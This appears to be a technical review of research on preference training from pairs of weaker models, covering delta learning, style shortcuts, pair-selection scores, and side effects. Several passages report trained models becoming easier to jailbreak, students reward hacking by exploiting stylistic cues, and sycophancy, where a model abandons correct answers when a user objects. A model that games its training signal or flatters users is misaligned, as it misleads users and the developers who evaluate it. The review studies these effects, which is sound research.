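| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

When Qwen 2.5 3B's responses were used as the chosen ones, the student's score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 it reached with the original data. The 0.4-point difference means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu team also picks its best seed. But matching the original data is impressive, because GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses lower than the original ones, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44.

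It is less clear that these responses were no better than the student's own. Qwen 2.5 3B, the chosen model, had nearly the same average as the student but was ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including by 32 points on MATH. Those seven account for about 85% of the student's total gain, so the student may have picked up some of Qwen's strengths. Copying can't explain all of the gain, because the student finished far above Qwen on LC-AE2 and nearly 6 points above it on GSM8K.

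The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B are a stricter test. The 1.5B model beat the student only on MATH and matched it on HumanEval+. It was behind on the other nine benchmarks, sometimes far behind, yet the student improved on eight of them and gained an average of 1.7 points across all nine. This is probably the paper's best evidence for delta learning, although the overall gain of 2.1 points is only about a third of the main result. A third dataset, which paired Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.2 1B, brought the student to 61.1.

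Several checks support the recipe. It always treats the larger model's response as better, and GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. Relabeling the data with GPT-4o's judgments gave a similar score of 62.9. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, gave 62.4. Training a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, on pairs from the small Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data. A preference for longer answers doesn't explain the gains, since the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. The rejected responses were longer partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

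Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1), so on this measure the chosen responses came from the weaker model. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because training on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the 3B model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B. The original Tülu data lowered it to 79.1. The prompts that all these datasets share may be part of the cause.

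Olmo 3 later used the same recipe with larger models. Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning traces, but *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a pair of models that made a stronger student worse. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that data from a single pair of models does worse than data from many.

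### How wide does the gap need to be?

To separate the effect of the chosen–rejected gap from that of chosen-response quality, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for each pair was the difference between the two models' average scores. The student was again Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

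Its average score rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve. Both datasets have gaps beyond the point where widening them improves the score, which helps explain why much weaker responses could match the original data.

Chosen quality mattered up to roughly the student's own level. Pairs with chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave a smaller gain than their chosen–rejected gap would predict. From the 3B model upward, better chosen responses added little. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's responses improved the student less than DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it may have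 had little left to gain by imitation.

For each chosen model, the paper reports the best result among its possible partners. The 1.5B model had only one smaller partner, the 3B model had two and the 72B model had six. Taking the best of six results should favor the largest model, which makes the lack of further improvement more convincing. The drop at 1.5B is less certain because it comes from a single pairing.

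Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen responses from the strongest model, the 72B, with rejected responses from the 32B or the 14B. If chosen quality mattered most, these datasets should have been among the best. During training on them, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behavior, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues' model did worst when the chosen responses were excellent and the rejected ones were nearly as good.

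Pan and colleagues started from the same student and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the gap. The two studies may have covered different parts of the same curve. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's response to the 1.5B model's in about 80% of pairs, a gap already wide enough to be on the plateau. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, that rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 on Pan and colleagues' reward scale, and every gap in their UltraFeedback tier experiment was above 2.2. If the scales are roughly comparable, all the datasets in that experiment were on the plateau, where making the rejected responses worse should do little.

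The benchmark also matters. Pan and colleagues found the largest benefit from chosen quality on LC-AE2, which is only one of the 11 scores that Geng and colleagues averaged.

### The geometry of two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in logistic regression, a much simpler setting where a model sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions, and it assigns an input to class 1 if the input lies on the arrow's side of the space. The true rule is also an arrow, $\theta^*$. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$:

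$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means guessing. On each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen response and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each training step moves the student in the direction

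$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where both teacher arrows have length 1.

Each teacher's arrow has a part that points along the truth and a part at right angles to it, which represents the teacher's errors. Subtracting one arrow from the other leaves $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the truth. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, even if both teachers are poor. What else remains is the difference between their errors. The student's first steps improve it if

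$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n > 0$$

where the noise term $n$ measures how far the error part of $v$ points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

Take a student with a cosine of 0.8 and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. Their accuracies are 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. If the noise term is zero,

$$\kappa = (0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$$

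which is positive, so two teachers who are both worse than the student can improve it. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the student gets better. At a student cosine of 0.95, the same teachers give only about 0.02.

The noise term is usually small because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With the numbers above and a student arrow of length 1, the paper's formula guarantees that at least 90% of random teacher pairs will improve the student once the space has about 3,000 dimensions.

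A positive κ guarantees that training helps at first, but the improvement can be tiny. With no noise, a student that has moved a distance $\lambda$ along $v$ has the cosine

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2\lambda}{\sqrt{(0.8 + 0.2\lambda)^2 + 0.36 + W\lambda^2}}$$

where $W$ is the squared length of the error part of $v$. The cosine peaks at $\lambda = 0.09/W$ and then falls. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, $W$ is 1.66. If the cosine between their errors is 0.9, most of the errors cancel and $W$ is only 0.17.

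| Teachers' errors | Student at start | Student at its best | Student after endless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 79.5% | 79.6% | 54.9% |
| Mostly shared | 79.5% | 80.4% | 64.3% |

In both cases, a student trained indefinitely ends up less accurate than the better teacher. As with the bold headings, the preference determines which way to change the model but not when to stop. To address this, the theorem fixes the amount of training in advance.

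Two teachers that make the same mistakes are therefore better than two that make different ones, which may be one reason to pair models from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often.

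But the same study found that more accurate models share more errors, so the better teacher may share more of the student's mistakes than the worse teacher does. This could make the noise term harmful. Suppose the student's errors have a cosine of 0.3 with the better teacher's errors and 0.1 with the worse teacher's. The noise term is then about 0.099 and κ falls to −0.007, so training makes the student worse from the first step.

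### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only two classes, so moving away from one label means moving towards the other. But a language model that moves away from a bad response can move towards any of countless others, many of them worse. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. It can't account for cases where the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one.

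Some predictions of the formula for κ don't match the experiments. Apart from the noise term, the formula depends on the teachers' quality only through the difference between them. Widening the gap should therefore always help, and very weak teachers should do as well as strong ones with the same gap. But the gains leveled off at a gap of 0.55, and chosen responses from the 1.5B model did worse than the formula predicted for their gap. The formula also doesn't explain why pairs from the two strongest Qwen models hurt the student, unless the noise term was large.

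The theorem also treats quality as a single direction, but Tülu's training data made it both better at math and easier to jailbreak.

### Learning from less wrong answers

An earlier study, *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024), went further and removed every correct answer from the sampled responses before training. It used tasks where some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, for example, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The study trained Llama 3 8B with DPO to prefer the less wrong answer in each pair. GPT-4o judged which answer was less wrong in most runs, and a formula used the ground truth to decide in the others.

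The table compares the average accuracy of eight such runs with the accuracy from training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones. In Knowledge Crosswords, the model has to fill in three linked facts.

| Task | Before | Less wrong over more wrong | Right over wrong, Llama's own answers | Right over wrong, three models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5 | 58.7 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
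| Shortest path | 14.2 | 22.5 | 15.3 | 26.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 8.0 | – | – |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average across the four tasks. The half of the runs in which Llama wrote all the answers itself still gained 4.2 points. Correct answers were far more useful for the crosswords. On shortest paths, Llama's own wrong answers worked better than its own right-over-wrong pairs.

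The test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each, so the figures for individual tasks are rough. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points on two related tasks that the model hadn't trained on, although its remaining wrong answers became less wrong.

More accurate labels did not produce larger gains in accuracy, which is more puzzling. If the model were learning only from the difference between the two answers, runs with perfect labels should have done best. Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation. If both wrong answers in a pair lose probability, some of that probability may go to correct answers. Part of the gain would then come from avoiding wrong answers in general, regardless of which answer in the pair was better.

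### Borrowing an improvement from a smaller model

A weak model can also provide a useful contrast with an earlier version of itself. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with DPO, measured how its probabilities changed, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to change in the same way. The target for the strong model is

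$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

This has the same form as DPO's optimum for a fixed dataset, with the weak model's two versions in place of the chosen and rejected distributions and γ in place of β. A small γ amplifies the change. On ArenaHard, the small model had only improved from 2.4 to 4.0, but the large one rose from 39.7 to 49.6. Ordinary DPO on the same preference data left the large model at 39.3.

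The method's only guide was the weak model's probabilities, but it applied them to UltraFeedback texts, many of which came from stronger models. Those texts may have affected the results, because when *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) repeated the method using only text written by the weak model, the method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's LC-AE2 score from 32.3 to 18.6.

That paper's own method, ConG, uses the contrast earlier, while the weak model is writing the training data. At each step, the weak model picks the token with the highest value of

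$$\log\pi_{\text{after}}^{\text{weak}} - (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{before}}^{\text{weak}}$$

from those that the trained version considers reasonably likely. With α = 1, this is ordinary decoding. A smaller α favors tokens that training made more probable. The strong model first goes through SFT on the resulting answers. It then trains with DPO, which prefers those answers to its own new ones. The scores below average four results from AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, with Qwen2.5-3B as the weak model.

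| Model and training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 22.8 |
| 3B, after DPO | 37.8 |
| 7B, before training | 35.2 |
| 7B, SFT on the trained 3B model's ordinary answers | 35.9 |
| 7B, SFT on its contrastive answers | 48.0 |
| 7B, the same SFT followed by DPO | 52.7 |

Contrasting the weak model's two versions made its answers much more useful, since ordinary answers from the trained version barely helped. However, this doesn't meet the first condition of delta learning. After DPO, the 3B model already scored higher than the untrained 7B model, and its contrastive answers were probably better still. SFT on those answers produced nearly three-quarters of the total gain, so most of the improvement came from imitation.

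## What does the model learn from the difference between the two responses?

The DPO loss rewards a model for learning any difference between chosen and rejected responses that recurs across the dataset, including differences unrelated to quality.

### Does the final answer have to be right?

*Decomposing the Delta* studied this question in math, where a program can check the final answers. The student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, and the training data covered 16,500 problems. In one dataset, the chosen responses were correct reasoning traces from the strong model DeepSeek R1, and the rejected responses were incorrect traces from the same model. In the other, the chosen traces came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from the smaller s1-3B, and neither set was checked for correctness.

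SFT on the chosen DeepSeek traces improved the student, while SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse. DPO improved it by similar amounts with both datasets. This fits delta learning, although s1-7B scored higher than the student on GSM8K (91.5 vs. 87.6). On AIME 2024, it scored far lower (18.5 vs. 61.0).

The researchers then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used increasingly strong chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. The student's math scores hardly changed, but its science and code scores kept rising. A judge model rated the traces from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. On that quality, the average gap between chosen and rejected traces grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

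The paper attributes the gains outside math to this wider gap, but the chosen traces were also getting better. The chosen model, Nemotron-49B, led the student by about 16 points on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench but only 3 on MATH, so the student may have gained more outside math because the chosen model was further ahead there.

Another experiment varied whether the responses were correct while using the same model, Nemotron-4B, to write them all. The researchers used its responses to 3,500 problems to build four datasets, pairing a correct or incorrect chosen response with a correct or incorrect rejected one. The student averaged about 71.1 in math before DPO and improved with all four datasets. Its math score after training was lowest (71.9) when both responses were wrong and highest (73.0) when only the rejected response was wrong. In science, scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3 and were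 slightly higher when the rejected response was wrong.

It is odd that preferring wrong answers to right ones helps. The paper's proposed explanation is that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That doesn't explain the result well. Wrong answers usually come from worse reasoning, so pairs that prefer them to right answers should on average teach worse reasoning too. The paper describes no rule for choosing the better trace when both answers are right or both are wrong, so those labels are presumably arbitrary.

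A rough calculation shows how little the labels may have mattered. Suppose training on these texts has an effect $c$ whatever the labels are, and preferring right answers has an effect $d$ that changes sign when the labels are reversed. Right over wrong gained 1.9 points, and wrong over right gained at least 0.8, since it did no worse than wrong over wrong:

$$c + d = 1.9, \qquad c - d \ge 0.8$$

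Adding these gives $c \ge 1.35$. If the two effects add, at least 70% of the gain from right-over-wrong pairs did not come from preferring right answers.

Some of that common gain may be an artifact. The researchers kept the best checkpoint before training converged, which can make random variation look like improvement. The student may also have benefited from any training on Nemotron-4B's text, since that smaller model scored slightly higher than the student on GSM8K and MATH. Shuffled labels also raised the score in the introspection experiment. The safest estimate of how much the student learned from correctness is the difference between the four datasets, which was at most 1.1 points in math.

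In another test, the student trained on only the pairs with the widest judged gaps. The top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as all 16,500, and the coherence of the steps was the most reliable quality to select on. But the top 1,000 pairs selected for coherent steps overlapped by 87% with those selected for a coherent overall strategy, so the test can't separate the effects of the two qualities. The paper also doesn't compare these subsets with random ones of the same size, which might have done nearly as well.

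### How style can reveal the label

A model can use an incidental difference between the two responses only if that difference predicts which one was chosen. Curci and colleagues calculated how well such a difference predicts the choice when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one.

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's, with $p_c$ the larger. Someone who sees only this feature should guess that the response with a list is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither have a list. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

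$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

Suppose the chosen model uses lists in 70% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. In 49% of pairs, only the chosen response has a list, and in 42%, both or neither have one. Guessing that the response with a list is the chosen one, and picking at random when the two match, is therefore right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the same two models write all of them.

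Dataset-wide averages can also hide a shortcut. If the chosen model uses lists in 90% of its math answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the rejected model does the reverse, list use doesn't predict the label across an evenly split dataset. But within each subject it predicts the label 90% of the time, and a language model can easily tell math from code. The model can also combine weak cues. A majority vote over eleven independent cues, each right 70% of the time, is right about 92% of the time.

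The formula suggests two remedies. The first is to have one model write both responses, which makes $p_c$ and $p_r$ equal unless the labeling favors the feature. The second is to have many models each write both chosen and rejected responses, so that their habits partly cancel. Suppose model A uses lists in 70% of its responses, model B uses them in 30%, and a judge that ignores lists prefers A's response in 60% of pairs. The average difference is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, and lists predict the label only 54% of the time. Neither remedy works if the judge favors lists.

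### One pair of models or many?

Curci and colleagues tested this on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from five different model pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. The original data also beat data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on all six other student models, by 1.0 to 4.1 points.

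Length was an obvious shortcut in some of the new datasets. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs, compared with 55% of the original pairs. But length was not the only problem, because two datasets built from OLMo 2 models lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average even though the chosen response was longer in slightly less than half of their pairs.

Other features of style could still reveal which response was chosen. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, using responses to GSM8K problems. It scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo 2 datasets and 100% of the time for another dataset, which they picked as an extreme example. They give no such figure for the original data, so it is unclear how much less revealing its style was.

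The share of pairs in which the chosen response gained on the rejected one during training was about 27 percentage points higher with single-pair data than with the original data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the students lowered the loss by exploiting style without getting better at the tasks. The figure alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because a larger difference in real quality would also make pairs easier to learn, but the disappointing benchmark scores make that interpretation more plausible.

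The main comparison changes both the models that wrote the responses and the method of ranking them. To test diversity without a judge, the researchers built two more datasets. One pooled the models from the earlier pairs. The other grouped nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, and the response from the higher tier was always the chosen one. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks.

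| Student | Single pairs, average | Same models pooled | Nine models in tiers | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |
| Average | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.01 | +2.54 |

Pooling the same models closed about a tenth of the gap to the judged data, and using nine models closed a little over a quarter. Even the quarter may overstate the benefit of diversity, because the tiers relied partly on IFEval scores, which ran from 77% for the best model to 16% for the worst, and most of the students' improvement was on IFEval. The wide range in instruction-following could have produced that improvement. The rest of the gap to the judged data may be due to the judge, or to differences between the models that wrote the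 responses.

The comparison is also less certain because the two datasets were tuned with different learning rates. Higher rates often damaged students trained on single-pair data, so the researchers tried lower ones for it than for the original data, and small updates naturally produce small gains. But the results show that Geng and colleagues' success with a single pair of models doesn't carry over to every student and dataset.

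### Changing only the labels

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) isolated the effect of the ranking method. They collected one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from the weaker Mistral 7B for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset, they always labeled Gemma's response as chosen. In the other, a reward model ranked the same pairs and chose Gemma's response about 70% of the time.

They also built datasets in which one model wrote five responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives LC-AE2 scores, judged by GPT-4o mini.

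| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model chooses | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Mistral only, best over worst | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemma only, best over worst | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Student's own, best over worst | 22.8 | 22.4 |

Relabeling the same pairs raised Llama 3.2's score by nearly 10 points, but Llama 2's by less than one. On ArenaHard, relabeling raised Llama 2's score from 6.7 to 10.6 but lowered Llama 3.2's from 14.9 to 13.6.

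Curci and colleagues' formula suggests one reason relabeling could help. A feature that predicts a response's author 90% of the time also predicts the fixed labels 90% of the time. With the reward model's labels, the difference between the two authors is multiplied by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the same feature predicts the label only 66% of the time. But relabeling also reverses the 30% of pairs in which the reward model preferred Mistral's response, so more accurate labels could also explain the improvement.

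There is some direct evidence that models learned style from the fixed labels. Gemma's responses contained more emojis than Mistral's, and models trained always to prefer Gemma's began using more emojis too. Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between pairs of Llama 3.2's answers from before and after training. Improvements in qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy made up 23% of the differences when Llama had trained on the fixed labels, and 38% when it had trained on its own responses.

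The single-model datasets did well, but style doesn't fully explain their advantage over the mixed pairs, because they also offered five responses to choose from instead of two. Llama 3.2 did slightly better with Gemma's responses than with its own, so training on its own responses was not essential.

### Measuring wanted and incidental differences

Huang and Goyal combined these ideas in a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

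$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator uses the reward model's scores, $r_c$ and $r_r$, to estimate how much better the chosen response is. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high when the chosen response is estimated to be much better than the rejected one but differs little from it overall.

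For example, suppose the chosen response leads by 0.04 on the reward model's scale, which makes the numerator about 0.01. If the responses are 100 edits and 20 units of log-probability apart, the DCRM is 0.01/121, or about 0.00008. If they are 500 edits and 200 units apart, it is 0.01/701, or about 0.000014. The chosen response is better by the same amount in both pairs, but the second pair has far more other differences that the model might learn.

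Across the datasets, the correlation between average DCRM and the improvement in LC-AE2 was 0.59. It was 0.43 for the reward lead alone and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability, so the combined measure is only slightly more strongly correlated with improvement than its best component.

DCRM can still be useful for choosing pairs from responses a developer already has. With Llama 3.2's own responses, picking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst responses raised LC-AE2 from 22.8 to 24.8. With Mistral's, it rose from 19.4 to 21.7. The gain for Llama 2's own responses was negligible. Small differences help only if they include an improvement. When the researchers dropped the reward lead and chose the most similar responses, Llama 2's score fell from 22.4 to 14.8.

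DCRM doesn't identify which differences are incidental. It penalizes every edit, including those that make the response better. A pair of responses that solve a problem by different methods would score poorly even if the method was what the model needed to learn. The experiments also covered only general conversation, where a good answer can often be close to a mediocre one.

### Safety pairs from a stronger model

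In safety training, a shortcut can leave a model vulnerable even when its loss and general benchmark scores look fine. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to rate the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the six models. A response counts as harmful if GPT-4o rated it 5, and the last column counts responses without a standard refusal phrase.

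| Chosen and rejected responses | Harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's over the student's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's over the student's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best over worst of the student's own | 14% | 54% |

All six models produced harmful output least often when trained only on their own responses, and they were far more vulnerable when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response. In a repeat of the comparison with general prompts, however, a model's average score on general benchmarks differed by at most 2 points between response sources.

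The order of the last two rows depends on the measure. Training on the 11-model pool produced more explicit refusals, while training on the student's own responses produced fewer answers that GPT-4o rated fully harmful. The study reports no rates from before DPO, so it can't show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models worse or just failed to make them safer.

Wang and colleagues blame superficial differences between the two sources of responses. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate them from the rejected responses almost perfectly. The best safety results came from datasets in which chosen and rejected responses were neither very easy nor very hard to separate.

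They could not find the feature responsible. In a similar dataset, which paired human-preferred responses with the student's own, the attack success rate was 51%. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses changed it to 49%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores changed it to 53%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%.

Another possible explanation is that always rejecting the students' own responses pushed the students away from refusing, whether or not they learned to detect GPT-4o's style. They had already been through SFT on safety data, so some of their responses were probably good refusals. When the reward model instead compared a student's own responses, it could choose those refusals. In *AIR*, always rejecting the model's own response also hurt results.

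In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the developers first paired a human-written refusal with the SFT model's ordinary response to an unsafe request. The human refusals were very improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, and used those as the chosen responses instead. They report that this taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without the same side effects, but they give no numbers.

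The self-written refusals remove the difference in authorship but keep the difference that matters, which is whether the response refuses. If the chosen response to every safety prompt is a refusal, a model could still learn the shortcut of refusing anything that sounds dangerous, so developers need to test it on harmless requests too.

### Traits that no single pair shows

Contrast can also transmit traits that developers don't want. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. After a model correctly answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user challenged it with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The researchers tested the models on the same 1,000 questions, which every model initially answered correctly.

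The version of OLMo-3-7B that answers without thinking traces changed its answer in 12.5% of cases after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Nearly half of its DPO pairs had a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. After training on only the Qwen pairs, the model changed its answer in 38.1% of cases (the paper's main text says 35%), compared with 21.1% after training on only the judged pairs.

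To see where the trait came from, the researchers trained students on 15 pairs of models and compared the students' rates with those of the models that wrote the data. These are six of the results:

| Chosen model | Its rate | Rejected model | Its rate | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |
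| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |

Qwen3-32B gives in much less often than OLMo 2 32B, but it produced a far more sycophantic student. A student's sycophancy seems to depend on how the chosen model compares with the rejected one. The student also gave in much more often than Qwen3-32B itself, much as the student in the headings experiment exceeded its chosen responses. Across the 15 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation between students. This is roughly what the formula for DPO's optimum would suggest, since it depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions.

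The last two rows don't fit, because Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its responses nearly doubled the student's rate of giving in, and rejecting them roughly halved it. In the Qwen and Llama families, the student became more sycophantic whenever the larger model's responses were chosen. The students may therefore have learned some other behavior of larger models that made them more willing to change their answers. The 15 results are also less informative than 15 independent results would be, because many share a model or are the same pair reversed.

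Imitation explains some of the rise. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. Six other contrastive methods gave rates from 32.4% to 44.5%, so the effect is not specific to the DPO loss.

The training data contained almost no examples resembling the behavior. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The researchers found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. An LLM judge rated how strongly each response agreed with the user's views, and the chosen responses agreed no more than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

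Attempts to find the responsible pairs also failed. The researchers used the model's internal activations to rank the pairs by how closely they matched the change in behavior, but removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the largest removal left at least 65,000 of the 125,000 Qwen pairs. Random subsets of 50,000 and 75,000 pairs gave rates of 27.3% and 31.1%, so removing 60,000 ordinary pairs should barely matter. The test still makes it unlikely that a small group of bad examples was responsible, unless the ranking method missed them. A different method picked the 25,000 pairs that should encourage sycophancy most, and with the usual training settings they had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

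The result held for another student. Tülu-3-8B changed its answer in 11.4% of cases after SFT and 7.0% after DPO on its original judged data. With the same prompts, but with Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the rate rose to 27.0%. The researchers recommend taking both responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B have similar levels, and that pair still doubled the student's rate, so developers also need to test the trained model.
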